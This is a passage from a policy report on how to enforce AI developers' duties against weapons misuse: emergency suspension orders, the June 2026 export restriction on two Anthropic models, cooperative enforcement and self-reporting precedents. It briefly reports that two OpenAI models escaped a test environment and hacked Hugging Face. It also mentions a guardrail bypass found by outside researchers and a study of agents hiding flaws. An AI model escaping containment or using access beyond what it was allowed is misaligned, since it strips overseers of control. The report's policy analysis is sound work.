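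Compulsory insurance therefore makes sense for attacks that do millions or perhaps a few billion dollars of damage. For an epidemic, neither insurance nor liability can replace the precautions a developer takes before releasing a model.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Under section 8 of the bill before the US House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would not depend on what the company can pay. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need their agreement.

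An order could cover a model's development, its release or its use by the developer's own staff. The Secretary could also issue a narrow order, such as one that stopped a model from answering unverified users' virology questions until the developer repaired its filter. An order would also apply to altered versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, unless it excluded them.

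| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Steps beforehand | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time | A provisional order still in effect, and a decision on any hearing the developer requested |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable if a new finding supports it |
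| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until a final order exists | A federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

Every order must identify the models, describe the source of the danger, set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the restriction. If a repair would remove the danger, the order must also describe the repair. Congress would receive a copy within three days.

A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would also judge whether it does. If the developer requested the hearing on the last day, the decision might come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

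The Secretary must lift an order once its stated conditions are met or the risk has passed, and must answer within 14 days when a developer applies to have it lifted. A court could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, a model that might help with an attack years from now presents such a risk today. A court might require something more urgent, so Congress should say which reading it intends. A strict urgency requirement would work badly for weapons misuse, because an attacker may get the model's help long before anyone sees a threat.

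Breaching an order for 45 days could cost $450 million. Anyone who wilfully breached an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years, which would deter managers even at a company with few assets. But an order would bind only the developer and people who knowingly acted with the developer, not strangers who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

### Narrower and wider powers

Anthropic's October draft would give the Commerce Department less power, because the department would have to persuade a federal judge. Tech Times UK, citing Politico, reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The list does not include chemical weapons. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report an imminent risk, even if they noticed the danger earlier.

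Having a judge decide on emergency orders better protects developers against political pressure. A narrow list of dangers that justify an order makes sense only if it includes the ones that matter. There is little reason to let a judge stop a model that helps with a pathogen but not one that helps with a nerve agent.

Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further. It would ban deploying models without federal testing, even if officials had not found an emergency. The Senate text sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. Biometric Update notes that the ban would cover open-source releases, which makes it better suited than an emergency order to models that nobody can recall.

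Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Lieu's office. It would generally cover systems that used more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. A duty to prepare for a shutdown is useful even if officials gain no new power to order one, since a developer may need to act before they do.

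Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Without relying on any of these bills, the Commerce Department has already forced a developer to withdraw models, over concerns about hacking rather than biological or chemical weapons. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer guardrails, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its guardrails should have kept it from discussing.

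At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Many accounts say that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, a figure that comes from unnamed sources close to the company. One told Fox Business that officials had asked in an initial phone call, without giving details, for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) gives a similar account. The 90-minute deadline therefore appears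 to have been part of a request made before the letter. The order itself took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic denied refusing. It tested the findings on other models and reported that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that security experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models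 had the same weakness.

Anthropic stands to benefit from this account, but comparing models was the right test, because withdrawing one model would protect very little if anyone could get the same help elsewhere. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) gives this as a reason the restriction was hard to sustain.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more coding requests that were harmless. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the models no longer needed an export licence, in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. SecureBio reports that the Commerce Department keeps the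 right to reimpose the controls.

The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to model access. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that remote use of a model clearly counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

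Officials concluded that a developer must respond quickly and fully when the government raises a concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He acknowledged that no other departments had formally reviewed it, and said this type of letter did not require them to. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with voluntary testing. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach, including its use of private letters instead of general rules.

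Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, worries more about security, because sudden bans take useful tools away from the people who repair software and give allies a reason not to rely on American models.

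Section 8 would have improved this process by requiring the Secretary to explain the danger and state what would end the order, and by allowing an order that restricted only hacking-related requests. But the restrictions lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could have lasted 45, so they could still have ended before any court examined the evidence.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to avoid section 8's procedures could describe the danger as less than catastrophic and send another export letter. Developers would then have the least protection when the danger was smallest. Congress could close this gap by requiring similar reasons and review for any order that withdraws a model on safety grounds.

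A dispute over biology would be harder to settle in 18 days. Anthropic could check the cyber findings by running the same requests through other models, because a software vulnerability can be confirmed on a computer. Nobody can run a laboratory trial that quickly, so the Secretary would have to rely on test scores and experts' judgement. Section 8 requires a technical assessment for a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for one, which the section doesn't require. Congress should require the Secretary to publish methods for biological and chemical weapons before an emergency arises.

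## The case for cooperative enforcement

Fines, lawsuits and emergency orders can only correct flaws that somebody has found, and the people most likely to find a weak guardrail work for the company that built it. Advocates of cooperative enforcement want those people to look hard and report what they find, and would reserve punishment for developers that hide flaws or refuse to fix them. The argument has four premises:

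1. Developers know more about their models and guardrails than any regulator does.
2. Attacks, guardrails and tests change too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.
3. A developer that expects punishment for every flaw has a reason not to look for flaws.
4. A developer that finds a flaw early can repair it before anyone gets hurt.

If all four are true, a regulator prevents more harm by rewarding developers that find and fix flaws than by fining them for having any.

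### How well the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes that developers know more about their models than regulators do. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, accepts this even though it criticises self-regulation. It predicts that companies will restrain themselves only as far as doing so improves their reputation, holds off tougher rules or reduces their liability. A regulator therefore needs developers' knowledge but can't rely on their judgement alone.

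The claim that AI is changing quickly is also well supported. Experts who met to discuss AI and biology told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that testing of frontier models lags behind their capabilities. Rapid change is a reason to avoid detailed rules, however they are enforced, but it doesn't favour cooperation over punishment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also starts from the difficulty of licensing a fast-moving technology. It proposes making developers presumptively liable for part of the harm when someone maliciously uses their AI to cause serious damage, for example by building a weapon of mass destruction. Developers would choose their own guardrails and have a financial reason to keep improving them.

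The case for cooperative enforcement depends on the claim that punishment discourages developers from looking for problems, but the evidence on AI developers is limited. The best evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that fear of liability leads companies and their insurers to favour lawyers over safety engineers, and to bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites cyber insurance as an example. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) proposes that sanctions weaken developers' own motivation to act openly and that rewards such as bug bounties strengthen it, but this is a theoretical model. As a counterexample, Anthropic disclosed, when SB 53 was already in force, that its biology filters had been off for some contractors.

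Early repair is realistic when the developer runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI gave SecureBio a repaired version of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after receiving SecureBio's preliminary findings. With an open-weight model, early repair is realistic only before release. Even on a developer's own servers, a repair can't take back answers people have already received.

### What biosecurity groups propose

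SecureBio applies the argument to biological guardrails, proposing to offer "liability protection to developers that submit their models to testing and address identified risks". It reasons that developers already face legal risk if their models contribute to harm, so protection would give them a reason to find and reduce biological risks before release. SecureBio doesn't say which lawsuits or fines the protection would cover, or who would decide whether a fix was good enough.

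The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) proposes combining binding safety requirements with tax credits, preference in government purchasing, liability safe harbours and other incentives for organisations that carry out independent audits, DNA screening and thorough attacks on their own systems. *The Dual-Use Frontier* proposes a stricter approach, in which government-licensed private auditors could impose requirements and fines on developers. It would also tie limited liability protection to certified compliance with technical standards.

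Two of these three proposals still rely mainly on compulsion, and even the third, SecureBio's, would make testing a condition of selling to the government. All three are about biology. The same reasoning would apply to chemical weapons, but hardly any tests exist for them, so a safe harbour for developers that test their models and fix the problems they find would be of little use there.

### Scholz's repeated game

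The political scientist John Scholz gave the theory its classic form in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). He treated the regulator and the firm as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by taking advantage of the other, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The regulator can overlook technicalities and give the firm time to fix problems, or it can enforce every rule strictly.

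With invented payoffs, where higher is better, one year of the game might look like this:

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 3, regulator 3 | Developer 0, regulator 5 |
| Developer evades | Developer 5, regulator 0 | Developer 1, regulator 1 |

If they play only once, the developer does better by evading, no matter what the regulator does, and the regulator does better by being strict. Each gets a payoff of 1, although each could have had 3.

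Playing every year changes this. Scholz's regulator starts out flexible, turns strict when the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the regulator stays strict for good after it catches an evasion. A developer that evades gains 2 points this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later year (1 instead of 3). If a point next year is worth *w* times a point this year, the later losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today. Complying pays when:

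2*w*/(1 − *w*) > 2, or *w* > 0.5

A developer will comply if *w*, the value it places on next year relative to this year, is above 0.5. If the regulator takes two years to notice a violation, the developer collects the extra 2 points twice before its losses begin, and complying is the better choice only if *w* is above about 0.71. Cooperation therefore depends on good tests, because a regulator that can't see which users a filter covers can't respond when the developer switches it off.

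Cooperative enforcement also depends on the company and the regulator expecting to deal with each other again. A company that thinks its next model will determine whether it survives may care little about how a regulator treats it in three years. An agency that loses its leaders every few months can't convincingly promise to remember who cooperated.

Scholz's model fits weapons misuse imperfectly. Its regulator can tolerate losing one round and retaliate in the next, but a single lapse in a biology guardrail could, in the worst case, contribute to an epidemic. That is a good reason to test AI models before release, even when the developer has always cooperated.

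### The pyramid from persuasion to sanction

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned this strategy into an enforcement plan, drawn as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes civil penalties, then seeks criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Most cases should end near the base because the firm knows that harsher sanctions can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will have trouble using it, since everyone knows it is too severe for most offences.

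The federal government seems to have no enforcement options for frontier models between voluntary testing and measures as severe as the export-control letter that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. A public warning, an order to fix the problem by a deadline or a moderate fine would have given officials intermediate options.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) examined seven American compliance regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They designed a government-run regime with a fuller set of steps, including corrective action plans, graduated penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure of non-compliance. They expect a high likelihood of compliance under it, and a low one under self-regulation with voluntary collaboration. These estimates rest on judgement and concern AI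 companies' security more than their biological guardrails, but they fit Scholz's reasoning.

### When reporting a flaw pays

Suppose a developer discovers that its biology filter hasn't been running for some users. It can report the flaw and pay a reduced fine, or say nothing and hope. If it cares only about money, it reports when:

fine after reporting < chance of discovery × full fine

| Case | Fine after reporting | Chance of discovery | Full fine | Expected fine if silent | Choice |
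|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 million | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | Stay silent |
| More relief | $10 million | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | Report |
| Better detection | $30 million | 40% | $100 million | $40 million | Report |
| Higher fine | $30 million | 20% | $200 million | $40 million | Report |

More relief, better detection and a higher fine can each lead a developer to report, but other costs can reverse that decision. If a report also led to $15 million in lawsuits that the developer could otherwise expect to avoid, reporting would cost $25 million even with the greater relief, and the developer would stay silent.

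Relief also makes flaws cheaper for the developer. In the second row, the expected cost of a flaw falls from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer has less reason to prevent flaws. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell offered a solution in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The regulator sets the fine for those who report, about $19 million here, just below what they could expect to pay if they stayed silent. Developers then report, and deterrence hardly changes.

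Developers also need a reason to look for flaws. Suppose the regulator fines a developer only $40 million for a flaw it didn't know about. A developer that never checks then expects to pay $8 million (20% of $40 million), which is less than the $10 million it would pay after checking and reporting. To get developers to check, the law has to either lower the fine for reported flaws below $8 million or require testing. Requiring testing seems better, because lowering the fine that far would make flaws almost free.

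Penalties can also change how a flaw is hidden. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models this for AI agents in training and finds that a penalty can favour concealment whenever concealment is less burdensome than the penalty it avoids. In its simulations of agents on a shared network, introducing a reward for reporting before introducing the penalty improved reporting. These results are only suggestive for companies, but the condition for concealment is much the same as the one in the table.

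### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, was a response to that failure. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA cannot punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, but it waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and they have had no violation in the past five years. The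 system has collected about two million reports.

Those reports show that people will disclose mistakes when they trust the recipient and get something in return, but not how many crashes the system prevented, since training, aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. Before an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, officials had information showing that helicopters and airliners often came close to each other near the airport, but they hadn't fixed the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board counted 15,214 such occasions in just over three years.

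In 2015 the FAA extended the cooperative approach to its ordinary enforcement. Inspectors now usually respond to honest mistakes and flawed procedures by seeking training or a change of procedure, and reserve legal action for reckless, deliberate or repeated violations. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that the FAA had never evaluated whether this made flying safer. That year the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for letting Southwest Airlines keep flying 88 second-hand aircraft in unconfirmed condition, which had carried about 17 million passengers. Aviation therefore offers good evidence that confidentiality brings in reports, but much weaker evidence that lenient enforcement improves safety.

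### Peer review among nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own inspection body, sends experienced staff from other plants to each site about every two years. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Better maintenance and fewer unplanned shutdowns help explain the rise, but federal rules also became stricter and operators faced more competition, so the institute deserves only part of the credit.

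Peer pressure alone was not enough to fix the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) recounts that the institute criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987, federal regulators learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then told the company's board that its managers were to blame, and the top executives left. The plant stayed closed for about two years. Fellow operators had understood the problem well before the shutdown, but the company changed its leadership only after the government used its strongest sanction.

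Kierans and colleagues describe a worse outcome in Japan. They cite research finding that nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. An AI developer and a friendly regulator could make the same mistake if both preferred not to ask whether a biology test was hard enough.

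### Self-reporting under environmental rules

The audit policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) closely resembles the disclosure example. Since 1995 the agency has waived or reduced the punitive part of fines for companies that find and report their own violations. Under the current version, a company must report a violation within 21 days of discovery and normally repair the problem within 60. It gets the full waiver if it found the violation through a systematic audit, and a 75% reduction if it did not. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and repeats of the same violation within three years. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

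Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies reported to the EPA were typically minor compared with those the agency uncovered, and often concerned paperwork. A regulator could receive many such reports and still miss the serious problems.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently experienced an enforcement measure such as an inspection, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This is encouraging, but companies choose whether to report, and those that do may have been more serious about improving anyway.

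Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) adds two qualifications. Companies were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but also when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with poor records were much less likely to follow through. Together, the studies favour frequent inspection, relief for companies that report, and few threats against companies with good records. They give little reason to expect that leniency will reform companies with poor records.

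### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything. This can go badly, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this result and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing paid their salaries, and the FAA had too little information of its own to notice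 what they left out.

This is a strong argument against letting AI developers' staff certify their own biology guardrails for the government. It is weaker against licensed verifiers because they don't work for the developer, although a verifier that depends on one client could face similar pressure. Kierans and colleagues recommend that AI follow aviation's practice of documenting software and having outsiders validate it. But the 737 MAX software did what its specification required, and the specification was dangerous. An AI auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could similarly miss a dangerous flaw in the framework itself.

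The precedents support cooperation only when people who report are protected and the regulator inspects for itself and can impose a serious penalty. Any safe harbour for AI developers should meet the same conditions.

### A safe harbour for developers that test and fix

The main objection to SecureBio's proposal is that it could give careless companies immunity. A developer might buy an easy test, fix one small flaw and claim protection for everything else. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think the case for shielding developers is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented, even by following best practices.

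The EPA's conditions suggest an answer to the objection. A developer could avoid the punitive part of a fine if it found the flaw through a test that met an outside standard, reported it within three weeks, repaired it by a fixed deadline and had not had the same flaw before. It would still pay back what it had saved. If it had saved $5 million by leaving a filter off for some users, it would owe $5 million after a prompt report, but the full fine if an inspector found the flaw first.

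Protecting developers from victims' lawsuits is harder to justify, because victims would lose compensation to improve the developer's incentives. A narrower rule would let victims sue but limit the use of the developer's repair as evidence. American federal courts already generally bar plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence. But in a weapons case, an attacker might get help from a model in March, the developer might repair its filter in April, and the attack might come in December. The existing rule wouldn't cover that repair, because it came before the injury. Congress could extend the rule to prompt repairs that a developer had reported to the regulator.

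### Time to repair before a penalty

Corrective-action steps give a developer time to fix a flaw before it has to pay. The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the US House of Representatives, normally provides for these steps before an emergency order. But it doesn't require notice before ordinary daily fines, and it doesn't reduce those fines for developers that report their own breaches. The attorney general could decide not to sue, but a developer deciding whether to disclose a breach can't count on that.

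Critics of this approach object that every week spent on a repair plan is another week in which someone could get dangerous help, and that a company could keep promising to finish soon. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring temporary protection while the developer works on a permanent repair. If a filter doesn't run for one group of users, for example, the developer can block that group's virology questions the same day and take a month to fix the cause. A developer that refused the temporary measure should lose the grace period, because it would be using the time to avoid a burden rather than to solve a technical problem.

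### Confidential incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would also create a confidential channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Only officials with a specific need to know could see the reports, and from 2028 Congress would get an anonymised yearly summary.

The channel differs from aviation's in what it covers and who receives the reports. The bill defines a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a model's parameters, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by a model. A biology filter that was off for months but led to no known harm would probably not qualify, although other developers could learn from such a near miss. State attorneys general can also sign up to receive the reports and may then sue for fines, whereas pilots can tell NASA about their mistakes because NASA doesn't prosecute anyone.

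*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a system in which company staff, hired testers and independent researchers report problems to a coordinator. It would begin as a voluntary pilot and later become law. According to the paper, neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor CAISSI currently has a mandate to require or enforce such reports. With more staff and more independence from the White House, CAISSI might still be suited to collecting them because it can't punish anyone.

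Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Tens of thousands of pilots fly for American airlines, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a report that mentions a model's release month might identify its developer. The organization collecting the reports could wait until several companies had checked for the same weakness and then publish one combined notice. Software security researchers already do something similar when they report a vulnerability privately and publish it after the company fixes it.

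Secrecy also keeps customers and the public from learning that a company's guardrails failed. This is a fair objection if the secrecy is permanent, but publishing what failed and for how long, once it is repaired, would answer most of it. The collector would also have to pass on evidence of an actual attack plan immediately, as NASA does with reports of crimes.

### Protection for good-faith outside testers

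Outside researchers who look for weaknesses risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because their requests look like misuse and often break a company's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect them from both risks. To qualify, researchers would have to test under published rules, disclose responsibly, take no sensitive information and otherwise obey the law. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had met these conditions.

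Companies could do much of this now by publishing the rules and promising not to retaliate. But a company's promise can't bind the government, so testers would still need clear guidance on export law. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers near-total immunity but doesn't protect independent researchers, who may be the first to notice a flaw.

In biology and chemistry, someone who wants a dangerous answer could claim to be testing. Anthropic could not establish the intentions of the working scientists who got around its biological guardrails. Registration before testing would help, as would approved substitute questions that measure a guardrail without asking for weapons instructions. An unregistered researcher who stumbles on a serious weakness should still be able to report it safely, as long as they don't go on to collect more answers. Protection should not cover publishing a working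 attack before the developer has fixed the weakness.

### Regulators who become too close to companies

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Cooperation makes this more likely because officials and company staff meet often, share confidential information and may later want to work for each other.

The Belfer Center suggests independent funding, limits on staff moving between auditors and AI companies, and good pay for technical staff at licensed auditing firms. Brundage and colleagues would add an independent body to oversee the auditors. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and it would have several sources of funding.

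Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations, so that it could see if a captured official was favouring the company. In biosecurity, the group would need secure access to some dangerous material, so most campaign organisations would not qualify, but a specialist non-profit could. This would probably do more to prevent capture than employment rules, since officials can become too sympathetic to a company without wanting a job there.

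### Developers that will not cooperate

Some companies will hide flaws however generous the relief is. Cooperative enforcement works against them only if the regulator can find the flaw and impose a serious penalty. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against using tort liability to make developers bear the cost of the harms they cause, accepts that any sound system must make them bear it to a meaningful extent.

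Employees can make discovery much more likely by reporting wrongdoing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends banning retaliation against people who report it, and discusses paying them rewards. In the disclosure example, a whistleblower programme that raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 40% would persuade the developer to report without any change in fines. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* cautions that introducing very high sanctions and rewards all at once might give companies a reason to resist audits, and suggests expanding such programmes gradually.

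A legislature could therefore begin with a duty to test, a safe harbour and moderate fines, and set a date in the same law for the fines to rise. This would give companies time to find and report existing flaws cheaply, and a financial reason not to wait. The regulator would need its own inspectors from the first day, because a fine that depends on a developer's own report will not deter a developer that plans to hide a flaw.

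None of this affects a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no American staff, assets or government customers, because it has no fine to reduce or licence to lose. A government could restrict domestic companies from hosting the model or ask the authorities in the developer's country to act, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.
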